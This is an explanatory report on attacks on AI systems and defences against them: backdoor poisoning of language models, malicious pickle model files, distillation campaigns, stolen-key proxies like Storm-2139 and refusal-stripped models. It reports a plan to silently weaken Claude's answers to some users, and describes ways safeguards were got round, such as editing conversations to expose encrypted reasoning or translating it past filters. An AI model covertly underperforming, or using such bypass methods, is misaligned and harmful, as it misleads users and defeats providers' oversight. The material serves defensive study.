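There is little evidence that any of these programs has damaged a commercial model. The poisoned pages would have to reach a training set, and *Anti-AI in the Wild* points out that companies don't publish what their crawlers fetch or keep. The paper instead searched the index of Common Crawl, a public archive of web pages that many developers use. A match there would not prove that a developer had trained on the page, because developers filter the archive first.

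AdNews' *Poison groups are ‘lobotomising’ AI systems* (2026) reports that a coordinated group once got DuckDuckGo's AI search summary to say that Donald Trump had died of rabies. But a search summary relies on web pages retrieved when someone asks a question, so a false page can put an error in the summary without affecting the underlying model, and the error can disappear once the page is removed.

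Davies and Gal (2025), in *Poisoning Attacks on LLMs Require a Near-constant Number of Poison Samples*, report laboratory experiments in which 250 documents were enough to plant a backdoor in a language model. AISI, the UK government's AI Security Institute, which took part in the work, says this was true of all four model sizes tested, from 600 million to 13 billion parameters. The largest model was trained on more than 20 times as much data as the smallest, so the poison did not need to make up a fixed share of the data.

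The 250 documents behind that result all taught the model the same hidden behaviour, so the result doesn't show that 250 of Poison Fountain's pages would make a model worse at programming. Poison Fountain generates new text for each request, and its errors may pull the model in different directions and partly cancel out. Nightshade's designers chose pictures that all pointed towards one wrong concept to avoid this problem.

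Poisoned pages also have to survive the way developers prepare the data, which usually includes extracting the text, identifying the language, removing duplicates and filtering for quality. *Pretraining Data Can Be Poisoned through Computational Propaganda* (2026) models this process, which earlier studies had left out. In one set of tests, poison made up 0.1% of the training text. After the models were trained further on example conversations, as commercial chatbots are, its effect was weaker in the larger models.

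A large developer can afford elaborate filters, but a small company or university may train on whatever it collects. TechRadar's *The 'poison AI' movement wants to corrupt ChatGPT and Gemini* warns of "a huge risk of collateral damage", and small developers seem most likely to suffer it.

### Model files that run code

A malicious model file can do harm before the model processes any input. Many models come as pickle files, the standard format for saving Python objects. A pickle file contains instructions for rebuilding an object, and the program that opens the file follows them. Some instructions call a function by name. In a legitimate file, the function might assemble the model's parameters, but an attacker can name one that runs commands on the computer.

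Hugging Face has hosted more malicious files than the two ReversingLabs found. *ShadowPickle* (2026) cites a search of about 760,000 models on the site that found 91 malicious ones, or about one in 8,400. A different search found 14 among 12,793 models, or about one in 900. The searches used different detectors and samples, and each counted only what its detector could recognise, so the true rate is unknown.

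Most scanners read a model file's instructions without running them and check the named functions against a denylist of dangerous ones. This is a signature check, and it fails when an attacker uses a function that isn't on the list. A restricted loader refuses any function that isn't on an approved list. A run-time monitor lets the file open in a controlled environment and watches what it does.

Two studies compared these methods on the same 84 malicious and 252 clean files. The figures for ModelTracer come from *PickleBall* (2025), and the others from *I Don't Care How You Hide It, I Care What You Do* (2026), which introduces ModelShield.

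| Program | Method | Malicious files missed | Clean files flagged |
|---|---|---|---|
| ModelScan | Denylist | 9 of 84 | 16 of 252 |
| PickleScan | Denylist | 5 of 84 | 16 of 252 |
| ModelAudit | Denylist and rules for known flaws | 2 of 84 | 91 of 252 |
| ModelShield | Run-time monitor | 37 of 84 | 0 of 252 |
| ModelTracer | Run-time monitor | 40 of 84 | 0 of 252 |

ModelAudit missed the fewest malicious files but flagged more than a third of the clean ones, partly because it mistook ordinary parameter names for dangerous functions. The first two scanners each raised 16 false alarms, all because of a function that many clean models also use. On a large site where only 91 in 760,000 files were malicious, a scanner that wrongly flagged 6% of clean files would raise about 500 false alarms for every malicious file.

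The studies disagree about false alarms. *PickleBall* also found that ModelScan missed nine files, but it recorded no false alarms from the scanner. The studies may have used different versions or settings of ModelScan, whose denylist changes over time.

The run-time monitors may work better in practice than these results suggest. At least four of the files that ModelShield missed only wrote a harmless text file, with a name such as "YOUAREHACKED.txt". These were probably demonstrations by researchers, and there is little reason for a monitor designed to catch damage to flag them. But a monitor can also miss a harmful program that does nothing suspicious while it is being monitored. Restricted loaders blocked every malicious file in *PickleBall*'s tests, but they also reject legitimate models that need a function missing from the approved list.

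Another program, Fickling, shows how much test results depend on how unreadable files are counted. *I Don't Care How You Hide It, I Care What You Do* records it as flagging all 252 clean files and detecting only two malicious ones, because it could not read some of the file formats. *DITTO* (2026), which tests scanners on 1,051 models, counts unreadable files separately rather than as errors. A team that uses a scanner should check how it reports such files, because "no threat found" may only mean that the scan failed.

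Safer formats remove the need to guess which instructions are dangerous. Safetensors, for example, stores the parameters as plain numbers with their names and dimensions, so the file contains no instructions to run. The format can't prevent a backdoor in the numbers, or an attack hidden in another file that comes with the model, such as the altered chat templates described earlier.

Formats other than plain pickle need more care. *On the (In)Security of Loading Machine Learning Models* (2025) tested Hugging Face's scanners on malicious Keras and Skops files. One scanner missed all of them. It sometimes relied on a file's extension instead of its contents, so it failed to recognise a malicious pickle file as a pickle. Another caught some of the files but also flagged harmless Keras models. Hugging Face shows users the most severe label any scanner gives, which makes up for some misses but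 passes on every false alarm.

### Checking a dataset and a model before use

A team that receives a dataset and a model can start with the checks that don't require opening either one. Each check finds problems that others miss, so passing one isn't a reason to skip the next.

| Check | Dataset | Model | What it misses |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1. Provenance | Who collected it and from where | Who published it | Poison that an honest publisher passed on unknowingly |
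| 2. Format | Plain pictures or text, with no program needed to load them | Safetensors or a similar format | Altered pictures, false text and backdoors in the parameters |
| 3. Scan | Detectors for known tools, such as LightShed | Pickle scanners, and a reading of the chat template | New tools, and functions that are not on a denylist |
| 4. Isolated loading | Unexpected programs or connections when the files open | The same | Code that waits until later, and anything that does not involve code |
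| 5. Statistical tests | Unusual items, near-duplicates and wrong labels | Signs of a backdoor | Poison that looks normal by every measure used |

For the provenance check, the team can compare each file's checksum, a short code calculated from its contents, with the one its publisher lists. A match shows that the file hasn't changed since publication, though it may already have been unsafe then. Checksums are especially useful for a dataset of web links, because of the expired-domain attack described earlier.

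The team should identify the format from the file's contents, since the file name can be wrong. If the publisher offers a Safetensors version, the team can use that and never open the pickle file. Otherwise, the team has to convert the pickle file. Converting it means loading it, so this has to wait until the fourth step. The team then keeps only the converted copy.

Isolated loading needs a computer with no stored passwords, no access to the company's network and nothing the team needs to keep. The team records which programs start, which files change and which outside addresses the computer tries to reach. It erases the computer afterwards, even if nothing seemed to happen, because the monitors in the table missed almost half of the malicious files.

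Statistical tests come last because they take the most work. Suppose the factory from the earlier inventory receives 20,000 labelled photographs from a supplier who has labelled 100 photographs of defective parts as sound so that such parts will pass. No scanner would detect this, since the photographs are genuine and only the labels are false. If the factory inspects the parts behind 500 randomly chosen photographs, it has about a 92% chance of finding at least one false label. With only 20 false labels, the chance falls to about 40%. The factory could improve its chances by checking more of the photographs whose labels differ from its current classifier's predictions.

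Testing a model for a backdoor is harder because the team doesn't know what activates it. Suppose the trigger is two words from a vocabulary of 50,000. There are 2.5 billion possible pairs, and trying 1,000 a second would take about a month. For three words, it would take almost 4,000 years. The team therefore needs a more selective search. *Can we find whether models have been backdoored*, by Hughes, Xing and colleagues, describes some methods for detecting backdoors and finding their triggers. A search that finds nothing rules out only the kinds of trigger it could have found.

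Some poisoned data would pass both a careful reading and a filter that looks for suspicious content. *Phantom transfer and the basic science of data poisoning* describes training examples that gave models a favourable attitude to a chosen subject, such as Ronald Reagan or Catholicism, even though the researchers had removed every example that mentioned the subject. The effect appeared in models from several developers, including GPT-4.1 and Gemma-3.

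Because some poison will get through, the team should record the source of each training item and keep the previous version of the model. Shan and colleagues note that methods for making a large image generator forget particular examples are still impractical, so a developer who discovers poison after training can do little except return to an older version. The team can then use the record of sources to remove everything from the suspect supplier and retrain.

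## Stopping or weakening a tool while it is in use

An extraction pipeline or a jailbreak search keeps collecting answers while the defender decides what to do, whereas poison found in a dataset does no harm until someone trains on it. Against tools in use, defenders therefore need mild responses for weak evidence and stronger ones as the evidence builds up.

### From slowing a client to cutting it off

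The mildest response is to slow the client down. The Boundary Attack's 14,720 queries for one misleading picture would take about four hours at one query a second, and ten days at one a minute. A customer slowed by mistake still gets every answer. But an operator with 100 accounts, each limited to one query a minute, can spread the queries across them and finish in about two and a half hours, so slowing works mainly against people who have few accounts.

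Verification asks the account holder for something that is hard to produce in bulk, such as a phone number or company papers. By February 2026 Anthropic had introduced stronger checks for educational, research and start-up accounts, which it considered high-risk, according to Infosecurity Magazine's *Chinese AI Firms Hit Claude with Distillation Attacks, Anthropic Warns*. Weak checks stop few attackers, since Kiro-account-manager reads emailed confirmation codes automatically. Honest customers can usually pass a check, but strict ones shut out some of them, such as a student with no company behind them, so a provider can keep the strictest checks for its most sensitive products. Anthropic's *Claude Platform release notes* (2026) list one model, Claude Mythos 5.2, as available only to organisations that have passed a verification programme.

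Blocking a request stops the harm at once and leaves the account open. It also shows the attacker that something in the request set off a detector. Feng and colleagues used this signal in their attacks to learn the limits of stateful defences. Claude's refusals normally name the policy area as well, according to Anthropic's *Refusals and fallback*. This helps attackers as well as honest developers find the offending line in a prompt.

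Suspending linked accounts together is more forceful and needs better evidence. If a defender bans accounts a few at a time, the operator can replace them and work out what the remaining accounts have in common. In the Alibaba case, suspending both pools of accounts at once would have interrupted the campaign for longer than banning the first alone. But one false link can cut off a whole group, such as the language school's 1,000 students. A suspension is safer than a permanent ban because the defender can reverse it.

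A reseller's account may carry many people's traffic, so the response to misuse needs to be more targeted. On 20 October 2026 Anthropic launched user profiles, which let a reseller state which customer each request is for. Anthropic can then restrict that customer without affecting the reseller's other customers. This depends on the reseller's honesty, because a proxy operator could invent customers and let Anthropic restrict them one by one.

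Revoking a stolen API key immediately cuts off the thief and any of the owner's applications that use the key. If the thief is spending thousands of dollars a day, most owners would accept the interruption. Otherwise the provider can let the owner move the applications to a new key first. The owner also has to find out how the old key leaked, or the thief may soon have the new one. Since 5 November, Anthropic has let organisations list the internet addresses from which covered services will accept their requests. A thief who copies a key from an organisation that has done this can't use it with those services from an unlisted address.

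### When to wait before blocking

Blocking an account alerts the operator, so it is sometimes better to leave known accounts running while the investigation finds the rest. Suppose an operator has 2,000 accounts that each collect 100 answers a day, and the defender has linked 200 of them. If the defender bans those 200 now, the operator discards the payment cards that exposed them, and the other 1,800 accounts keep collecting a total of 180,000 answers a day. If the defender waits three days and links 1,800 accounts, it can ban them all together and leave the operator with 200.

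The delay lets the first 200 accounts collect 60,000 answers that an early ban would have prevented. After the larger ban, the operator collects 20,000 answers a day instead of 180,000, so the defender makes up the loss in about nine hours. This assumes that the operator doesn't replace banned accounts. If it can replace 200 in an afternoon, the early ban achieves almost nothing. If it needs a week to replace 1,800, the later ban slows collection for most of a week.

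Watching a campaign can also reveal its purpose. Anthropic followed MiniMax's campaign from data collection to the launch of the finished model.

Waiting to act is wrong when a single answer could do serious harm, or when a third party, such as the owner of a stolen key, is being billed. It also needs a deadline, because an investigator can always hope to find one more account while the campaign keeps collecting answers. The defender can limit the damage in the meantime by slowing the accounts under observation, if the operator is unlikely to notice.

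### Proof of work

A defender can slow a tool down without cutting it off by making each query take more computing time. Dziedzic and colleagues proposed this in *Increasing the Cost of Model Extraction with Calibrated Proof of Work* (2022). The server wraps each prediction in a puzzle that the client must solve before reading it. The prediction itself stays the same, so the model loses no accuracy. Dziedzic's team called the method the first proactive defence against extraction that preserves accuracy.

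A typical puzzle asks the client to find a number whose hash, combined with a value the server has chosen, begins with d zeros in binary. The only way to find one is to keep trying, and on average it takes:

attempts = 2ᵈ

The server can check the solution with one calculation. Each extra zero doubles the client's work and adds nothing to the server's.

To calibrate the difficulty of each client's puzzles, Dziedzic and colleagues estimated how much information that client's queries had drawn out of the model. They used PATE, a technique from privacy research that trains several models on separate parts of the training data and has them vote on each query. The more the models disagree, the more the answer reveals about any one part of the data. Extraction programs often send unusual inputs that split the vote, so their running totals and the difficulty of their puzzles grow faster than an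 ordinary customer's. The team reported that its puzzles increased an attacker's computing effort up to 100-fold and an ordinary user's up to twofold.

Suppose a laptop can make a million attempts a second. At d = 16, a puzzle takes about 0.07 seconds, which a customer would hardly notice. At d = 26, it takes 67 seconds. An attacker who needs 50,000 answers would spend 55 minutes on puzzles at the lower setting and 39 days at the higher one.

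That advantage depends on the attacker having ordinary hardware. Equipment a thousand times faster would cut the 39 days to about an hour, and companies that train AI models have plenty of fast equipment. Honest customers with old phones would wait the longest, because their processors are the slowest. The estimate is also made separately for each account, so an attacker who spreads the queries over thousands of accounts keeps every total low. Voting works well when the answer is one of a few labels, but it is harder to use on written text, because two good paragraphs on the same subject may have no sentence in common.

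### Making answers worse training data

A defender can also let the tool collect the model's answers but make them less useful for training, most simply by leaving something out, such as the model's reasoning. Reasoning is especially valuable for training another model because, as OpenAI points out, it can contain information that the final answer omits. AWS's *Extended thinking* explains that Claude 4 models return a summary of their reasoning to prevent misuse. Customers still pay for the full reasoning, not just the summary they receive.

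A language model writes one token (a word or part of a word) at a time, choosing each from candidates with different probabilities. *Antidistillation Sampling* (Savani and colleagues, 2025) describes a method that slightly shifts these choices towards tokens that would harm a model trained on the text. The paper calls the model that writes the text the teacher and the model trained on it the student.

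The defender doesn't have the attacker's student model, so it uses a stand-in called a proxy. Let g be the direction in which a small change to the proxy's parameters would most increase its error on some task, such as solving maths problems. Training on a token moves the parameters in a direction that makes the token more probable. If this direction points partly along g, training on the token makes the student worse at the task.

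Checking every candidate separately would be far too slow, because a model may have tens of thousands of them at each step. The method uses a shortcut. It keeps two copies of the proxy, one unchanged and one moved a small distance ε in the direction g. The harm done by a token t is then roughly:

Δ(t) = [log p(t; θ + εg) − log p(t; θ)] / ε

Here θ stands for the proxy's parameters and p(t; θ) is the probability that the proxy gives to t. If the damaged copy finds a token more probable than the unchanged copy does, the token is a harmful one to learn from. The teacher then picks its next token with a probability proportional to:

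exp( log p_T(t) / τ + λ · Δ(t) )

Here p_T(t) is the teacher's own probability, τ is the temperature (which controls how varied the text is), and λ sets how strongly the method interferes. When λ is zero, the teacher writes as normal. Suppose two candidate tokens have probabilities of 70% and 30%, τ is 1, and λ · Δ is −0.3 for the first and 0.6 for the second. The second token's probability then rises from 30% to 51%. Both tokens were already plausible, so a reader may not notice anything odd.

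The changes add up over a long answer, and some of them lead the teacher into mistakes. *What Does It Mean to Break a Distillation Defense?* (2026) reports that on GSM8K, a set of school maths problems, the student's accuracy fell by about 40% when the teacher's fell by 20%. This was at settings that left the teacher at least 70% accurate, and it is much better than the defender could do by just raising the temperature. But few customers would pay for a model that was a fifth less accurate, so a company could use such a setting only on accounts it already suspected.

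It is also unclear how long the damage lasts. *Distillation Defenses Easily Break After Reinforcement Learning* (2026) tested students after a second stage of training, common for reasoning models, in which a model practises on problems and learns from whether its answers are right. The paper concludes that this stage easily breaks the defences, including antidistillation sampling. It tested antidistillation sampling only on very small models (a teacher of 1.5 billion parameters and a student of half a billion), so the results don't show how a large developer's student would fare. Still, the second stage needs no further access to the teacher, and the defender can't prevent it.

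Weakening a model without users seeing it can also draw criticism, as Anthropic found in June 2026 when it announced Claude Fable 5. Anthropic wrote in the model's system card, a document about its abilities and safeguards, that it would make the model less effective on requests aimed at developing competing large models, without users seeing this. It expected to affect about 0.03% of traffic, from fewer than 0.1% of organisations, according to the passage quoted in *Thoughts on Claude Fable's silent safeguards*. Understanding AI's *Anthropic's Fable is the most locked-down public model we've ever seen* reports an immediate outcry. The AI researcher Nathan Lambert called the plan "appalling", and other critics feared that it would hinder academic research.

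Secretly weakening a model's answers makes the measure more effective against an attacker, who can't tell which answers to throw away, but it also makes mistakes hard to correct. A customer Claude openly refuses can complain or go elsewhere, but one who unknowingly gets weakened answers may blame their own work or publish an incorrect comparison of models. Anthropic now lists help with building competing models among the requests Claude openly refuses.

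### Anthropic's measures in autumn 2026

Anthropic combined several of these responses after the extraction campaigns of the spring and summer. Its *Strengthening our defenses against distillation attacks* (12 October 2026) claims a 90 to 99% fall in harvested data but describes the evidence as early.

Most of the work went into protecting Claude's reasoning, which Moonshot and DeepSeek had recovered from saved references. An API customer receives the reasoning as an encrypted "thinking block" and sends it back with the next message. According to Anthropic's help page *Preserved thinking*, a user could get Claude to decrypt and print the reasoning by editing the conversation before the block.

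The API now checks that a block comes back with the same instructions, tools and earlier messages that produced it. If they differ, the request fails, unless the developer has chosen to let the API remove the block and continue. Anthropic first applied the check to API accounts created on or after 31 August, because it saw the highest concentration of abuse among new accounts. The check covers every account using Claude Fable 5.2 and Mythos 5.2, which were released on 9 November.

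On four recent models, including these two, a block also works only in the account that created it or in a linked one, such as another account in the same organisation. An operator banned by Anthropic can therefore no longer move saved conversations to a new account and extract the reasoning there. The French technology site KultureGeek reports that Anthropic also stopped older models, which have weaker protections, from reading the blocks of recent ones.

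A two-stage classifier looks for requests that try to extract the model's reasoning directly. It presumably works like the cascade that Anthropic built for weapons questions. According to KultureGeek, Anthropic had internal and external teams attack the filters, then closed the gaps they found. Blocked requests include some that asked Claude to translate its earlier reasoning into another language. In a Reuters report carried by The Straits Times, Anthropic describes the classifier as "roughly as robust" as its safeguards against bioweapons.

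Anthropic also bans linked accounts faster, in some cases less than two hours after a campaign begins, KultureGeek reports. Since 24 September it has charged for some requests that Claude refuses before writing anything. Anthropic says the charge is meant to disrupt large-scale attempts to get round its safeguards. The charge applies to three categories in which the company measures few false positives: biology, help with competing models, and extraction of reasoning. Cybersecurity requests refused before any output remain free.

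### How far the results can be trusted

All these results are Anthropic's own measurements, and KultureGeek notes that nobody has audited them independently. The 90 to 99% reduction refers to reasoning tokens. According to The Straits Times, distillers now extract "10 to 100 times" fewer of them. That range is wide enough that distillers who used to take a billion reasoning tokens a month might now take 100 million or 10 million. The figure excludes final answers, which are less valuable but still usable for training.

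The total excludes any campaign that Anthropic didn't recognise. Some of the fall may also be due to operators moving to another provider. KultureGeek reports that Anthropic acknowledges it hasn't yet seen an extremely sophisticated and persistent attack on the new system. A defence tends to work best in its first weeks, because operators are still using tools built for the previous one.

OpenAI reports a similar improvement using a different measurement. In an internal test, an automated attacker that adapted to the defences tried to recover reasoning the model had generated earlier. It succeeded in 54.0% of attempts on average against GPT-6 Astra with its original safeguards, and in 0.2% against GPT-6.2 Astra with newer ones. Unlike this test, a count of harvested tokens may not involve an adaptive attacker. But OpenAI was testing its own models, and it measured how often one set of attacks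 worked, not how much data real operators obtained.

### What honest developers lost

The check on thinking blocks broke some legitimate programs, because editing earlier parts of a conversation is common. A program might put the current time into its instructions with every request, add a reminder and delete it later, or shorten a long conversation by summarising its older half. Anthropic's technical guide, also called *Preserved thinking*, lists all of these among the patterns that can now cause an error. A picture can also cause an error if the program refers to it by a web address and the image there changes. Sending the same request again doesn't fix these errors.

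The guide offers alternatives to most of these habits. Developers can add new instructions at the end of the conversation instead of rewriting the beginning, or let Anthropic's servers do the summarising. Developers without time to change the program can let the API drop the affected blocks, but Anthropic warns that this can make Claude write significantly more, at the customer's expense. An unchanged conversation is also cheaper to process because the API can reuse earlier work, and a leaked transcript no longer exposes the private information inside the encrypted reasoning.

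The classifier affects a different group of developers, those whose programs ask a model to fill in a "reasoning" field or a scratchpad before it answers. Many programs do this, and Anthropic lists both as common causes of a refusal for extraction. It recommends no fallback model for this category, so the developer has to change the prompt. Anthropic puts the classifier's false positive rate below 0.1%, but this average can be misleading. If the errors come from particular wording in a program's standing instructions, most customers lose no requests, while a few lose nearly all of them until they find the cause.

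The few honest users who are blocked by mistake also pay for the refused requests. Claude Opus 5.5 costs $4 per million input tokens, so a blocked prompt of 500 tokens costs a fifth of a cent. If a coding agent sends 200,000 tokens of a company's software with each request, a blocked request costs 80 cents, before any discount for reused text. A wrongly blocked request can therefore cost an honest developer 400 times as much as a failed attempt costs an attacker who writes short prompts.

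According to The Tribune, Anthropic says it also turned away significant revenue and trillions of tokens of traffic. At Opus 5.5's prices, each trillion tokens would have brought in $4 million to $20 million, depending on the mix of input and output.

### The price of a thousand answers

An operator's costs show how these measures work together. The average cost of one answer is:

A / (N · s) + c + b · (1 − s) / s

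Here A is the price of an account, N is the number of requests it sends before a ban, and s is the share of requests that get an answer. The token charge is c for an answered request and b for a blocked one.

Suppose an account costs $5, including the email address, the virtual card and a share of the proxy bill, and sends 600 requests a day. It sends 1,000 requests if a ban takes 40 hours, but only 50 if a ban takes two. Each request has 500 tokens and each answer has 2,000. Anthropic's release notes price Opus 5.5 at $4 per million input tokens and $20 per million output tokens, so an answered request costs 4.2 cents and a blocked one costs 0.2 cents. The table gives the cost of a thousand answers, with and without a classifier that blocks nine requests in ten.

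| Requests before a ban | Share blocked | Accounts | Answered requests | Blocked requests | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | None | $5 | $42 | $0 | $47 |
| 50 | None | $100 | $42 | $0 | $142 |
| 1,000 | 90% | $50 | $42 | $18 | $110 |
| 50 | 90% | $1,000 | $42 | $18 | $1,060 |

Faster bans alone triple the cost, and the classifier alone slightly more than doubles it. Together they multiply it by almost 23, because each account yields only five answers before it is banned. A set of 10 million answers would cost $10.6 million instead of $470,000. Charges for blocked requests make up only $18 of the $1,060 cost per 1,000 answers.

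The price of an account matters much more. If accounts cost 50 cents, the total in the last row falls to $160, less than four times what the operator paid before either measure. Verification helps even when it doesn't stop the operator, because it makes every replacement account more expensive.

Operators who use free accounts don't pay for tokens, so faster bans alone raise their costs from $5 to $100 per thousand answers. Someone with a stolen key doesn't pay for tokens either, and the key's owner pays for blocked requests. A provider that charges for refusals should therefore be ready to refund customers whose keys were stolen.

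## Removing tools at their source through courts, hosts and law

Bans and charges make a tool more expensive to run against one provider, but the operator can still run it against another. To take the tool out of circulation, a defender needs outside help, such as a court that can seize a website or a host that can delete code. Microsoft sued Storm-2139, the group it accuses of selling access to image generators through stolen keys.

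### Microsoft's case against Storm-2139

In late July 2024 Microsoft found that somebody was using its customers' API keys to make prohibited images with the Azure OpenAI Service, which runs OpenAI's models on Microsoft's cloud. Microsoft's *[Proposed] Amended Complaint* (2025) alleges that the group stole keys from several customers, including companies in Pennsylvania and New Jersey, and made thousands of harmful images. Microsoft did not know how the group had obtained all the keys, but its *Disrupting a global cybercrime network abusing generative AI* says that members collected exposed credentials from public sources.

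The group used two programs together. One, de3u, let users request pictures from OpenAI's DALL-E through a simple form, without writing code. Azure's service rewrites prompts as one of its safeguards against pictures of public figures, and de3u tried to stop it from doing so. The program also showed users when the content filter had rejected a prompt, which Microsoft says helped the group work out how to get round the filter.

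The other program was a reverse proxy that used the stolen keys. It saved each picture on an AWS computer before sending it to the user. It could also replace the metadata that identified the picture as made with Azure.

Microsoft sorts the members into creators, providers and users of the tools. The complaint names four people from the first two categories:

- Arian Yadegarnia, apparently in Iran, whom Microsoft links to de3u's code and download page
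- Ricky Yuen, apparently in Hong Kong, whom it links to a version of the proxy for Google's cloud
- Alan Krysiak, apparently in the United Kingdom, and Phát Phùng Tấn, apparently in Vietnam, whom it links to versions for Azure and several other companies' services

Microsoft dropped its claims against a fifth person, an Illinois resident whom it links to the proxy software, to avoid complicating a possible criminal case. The complaint also covers seven unnamed users. Four allegedly made abusive images, including sexual ones of celebrities. The other three had unlawful access but did not appear to have broken the content rules, so input screening would not have flagged their requests.

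Microsoft makes seven legal claims.

| Claim | What Microsoft alleges |
|---|---|
| Computer Fraud and Abuse Act | The defendants entered protected computers without authorisation and caused losses above $5,000 |
| Digital Millennium Copyright Act, circumvention | They got past the key system and content filters that control access to copyrighted software |
| Digital Millennium Copyright Act, trafficking | They supplied tools made mainly for that purpose |
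| Lanham Act, on trademarks | They distributed abusive pictures whose metadata named Microsoft as the source |
| Racketeering law (RICO) | They ran an organisation that committed fraud |
| Trespass to chattels | They interfered with Microsoft's computers |
| Tortious interference | They used up balances that Microsoft's customers had paid for |

The trafficking claim targets tools most directly, because a supplier can be liable without having used a stolen key. Microsoft seeks $200 to $2,500 for each of at least 2,500 violations, which comes to between $500,000 and $6.25 million for 2,500 violations. The claim depends on the argument that an API key controls access to copyrighted software. A defendant could reply that the key controls access to a paid service, and that users never wanted the software itself.

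An American court can act quickly against infrastructure in the United States, even though Microsoft may never collect damages from people in Iran or Vietnam. When Microsoft sued in Virginia, it cited the fact that the organisations that run the .org and .net domains are both in Reston, in that state. It filed the case under seal in December 2024, according to Akin Gump's *Microsoft Files Amended Complaint in Case Against Malicious Use*, so the defendants had no warning. Law360's *Microsoft Corporation v. Does 4-10 Operating an Azure Abuse Network* (2024) reports that filings made public on 10 January 2025 show a judge authorised the seizure of a website.

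The seized site was probably Aitism, which served the proxy network, since the complaint asks the court to secure its domain. The download page for de3u was on Rentry, a site where anyone can post text. Seizing Rentry's domain would have affected everyone else who used it.

The suit also helped Microsoft identify some of the ten defendants, who were unnamed when it first sued. It learned their names through its own investigation and through discovery, the legal process for obtaining evidence from others. After the filings became public, members speculated about who the defendants were and blamed each other. Someone posted a link to what they said was Yadegarnia's LinkedIn profile. Others published the names, personal details and photographs of Microsoft's lawyers.

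Suspected members also emailed the lawyers to accuse one another. One email described a proxy with more than 3,500 users, though its sender may have wanted to shift the blame. Microsoft takes the reaction as evidence of a strong deterrent. It shows that members feared being identified, but a frightened operator may continue under another name.

### What happened after the seizure

Law360's case page shows no judgment, and in February 2025 Microsoft was still only preparing to refer the group to prosecutors. Earlier cases suggest that such a suit could end in a default judgment, which a plaintiff can win when a defendant doesn't respond. The US District Court for the Eastern District of Virginia granted one in *Microsoft Corporation v. Does 1-18* (2014) and told Microsoft to mail the injunction to the companies that provided the domains. It granted another, along with a permanent injunction,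 in *Microsoft Corporation v. John Does 1-2* (2021). Such orders can be useful even if the defendants ignore them, because the domain companies are likely to obey.

It is hard to tell how much the Storm-2139 suit reduced the abuse. Microsoft says the group misused the stolen keys from at least July to September 2024, and would have continued if Microsoft had not cancelled and replaced them. The keys therefore stopped working about three months before the suit began. The seizure may have made the next batch of stolen keys harder to exploit, but nobody has published traffic figures from before and after the seizure.

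The complaint also shows that Yuen's version of the proxy used what appeared to be stolen Google credentials, and that other versions reached several companies' models. The operators could therefore have moved their customers from Microsoft to another provider without writing a new program, though there is no public evidence that they did.

Other groups continued the trade. Help Net Security's *Stolen AI access leaves companies with cloud bills of up to $1 million* (2026) describes findings by Google's threat researchers and Mandiant, its incident-response company. One service, Jet Night, sold unlimited access to advanced models for about $60 a month. One supplier of stolen keys to the service made more than 500,000 calls in under eight hours, leaving the victim with a bill of nearly $1 million. Covering that bill would have taken about 16,000 monthly subscriptions, which supports Google's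 view that the service could profit only by using stolen keys. Its repeated outages probably came when victims revoked the stolen keys.

The researchers did not connect Jet Night with Storm-2139. Their findings show that the suit did not end the market, but do not establish whether the same people are still in it.

Microsoft has since joined a much broader operation against EvilTokens, a service that broke into email accounts, and obtained an order from the same court in September 2026. EvilTokens wasn't an attack tool in the sense used here, but Computer Crime Research Center's *Microsoft Dismantles EvilTokens, an AI-Powered Phishing Service Tied to 12,000 Compromised Inboxes* shows how companies can act together against an operator. They seized about 50 websites, disabled more than 150 domains and banned hundreds of projects on Cloudflare, a web infrastructure company. OpenAI took part,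 a cryptocurrency exchange traced the operator's income, and London police arrested two men. An operator who loses websites, hosting and payment accounts in the same week has much more to rebuild than one who loses a single domain.

### What code and model hosts can remove

A host such as GitHub or Hugging Face can delete a project, close its owner's account and stop further downloads. It may act because the project breaks the host's rules, a copyright owner complains or a court orders it to. It can't delete copies that people have already downloaded. On many code hosts, users can also make a linked copy called a fork, develop it separately and later upload it elsewhere.

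The complaint links one version of the Storm-2139 proxy to GitGud, a smaller code host, and Yuen's version to GitHub. If GitHub had deleted Yuen's project, the code on GitGud would have remained.

The effect of removing a tool depends on what else someone with a copy needs to keep using it. No study has measured these effects, so the table is a judgement based on how the tools work.

| Tool | What a downloaded copy still needs | Likely effect of removal |
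|---|---|---|
| A client such as de3u | A running proxy and working keys | Large if the proxy goes too, because every copy stops working |
| An account farm | Updates when the provider changes its sign-up process | Small at first, then larger as old copies fail |
| An attack library | A model to attack | Small, because copies and the published methods remain |
| An open-weight model without refusals | A sufficiently powerful computer | Very small for anyone who already has it |

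### Models that no longer refuse

Programs that strip refusals from open-weight models are the hardest tools to remove. A provider can cancel a stolen key, but it cannot cut off a model running on a user's own computer. Once one person has run the program on a model and published the result, everyone else can download the modified model without using the program. Deleting the program from a code host would therefore leave the modified models available for download.

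A model host can delete those products too, but first it has to find them. Checksums identify only exact copies, so they miss the compressed versions that people routinely make to fit a model on a smaller computer. The host could instead ask each model a set of harmful questions, but a model that answers them may be one of the base models that developers often publish, which have learned to continue text but haven't yet been trained to refuse requests.

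Some people also have good reasons to want a model without refusals. Safety researchers can compare it with the original to study how refusals work, and a company can use it to write test attacks for its own filters. A toxicologist may need plain answers about poisons. A host could ask for a name and a purpose before allowing a download. This would deter some casual users and leave a record, but one approved user could republish the file.

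A developer has little control over a model after publishing its parameters. Many licences allow anyone to modify the model and share the result. If the licence forbids this, the developer can ask hosts to take copies down, but probably can't find copies on private computers. The developer's most effective option is to keep the parameters private from the start if the model's unrestricted answers would be too dangerous.

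### Laws on making, supplying and possessing attack tools

The Council of Europe's Budapest Convention of 2001 is the main international treaty on computer crime, and its members include the United States and Japan. Article 6 requires members to make it a crime to produce, sell, distribute or obtain for use programs "designed or adapted primarily" for illegal access, illegal interception, data interference or system interference. The person must act intentionally and without right. Possessing such a program is a crime only if the holder intends it to be used for one of these offences.

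According to the treaty's explanatory report, the drafters chose the word "primarily" as a compromise. They thought it would be too hard to prove that a program was made exclusively for crime, but they did not want to cover every program that a criminal might use. They expected the word to exclude most dual-use programs, meaning those with both lawful and criminal uses. Article 6 also exempts authorised testing and the protection of a computer system.

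Article 6 also covers passwords and access codes, which would presumably include API keys. Countries can opt out of most of the article, but not the part on selling or distributing access codes for criminal use. Prosecutors may therefore find it easier to charge someone who sells stolen keys than someone who sells the software that uses them.

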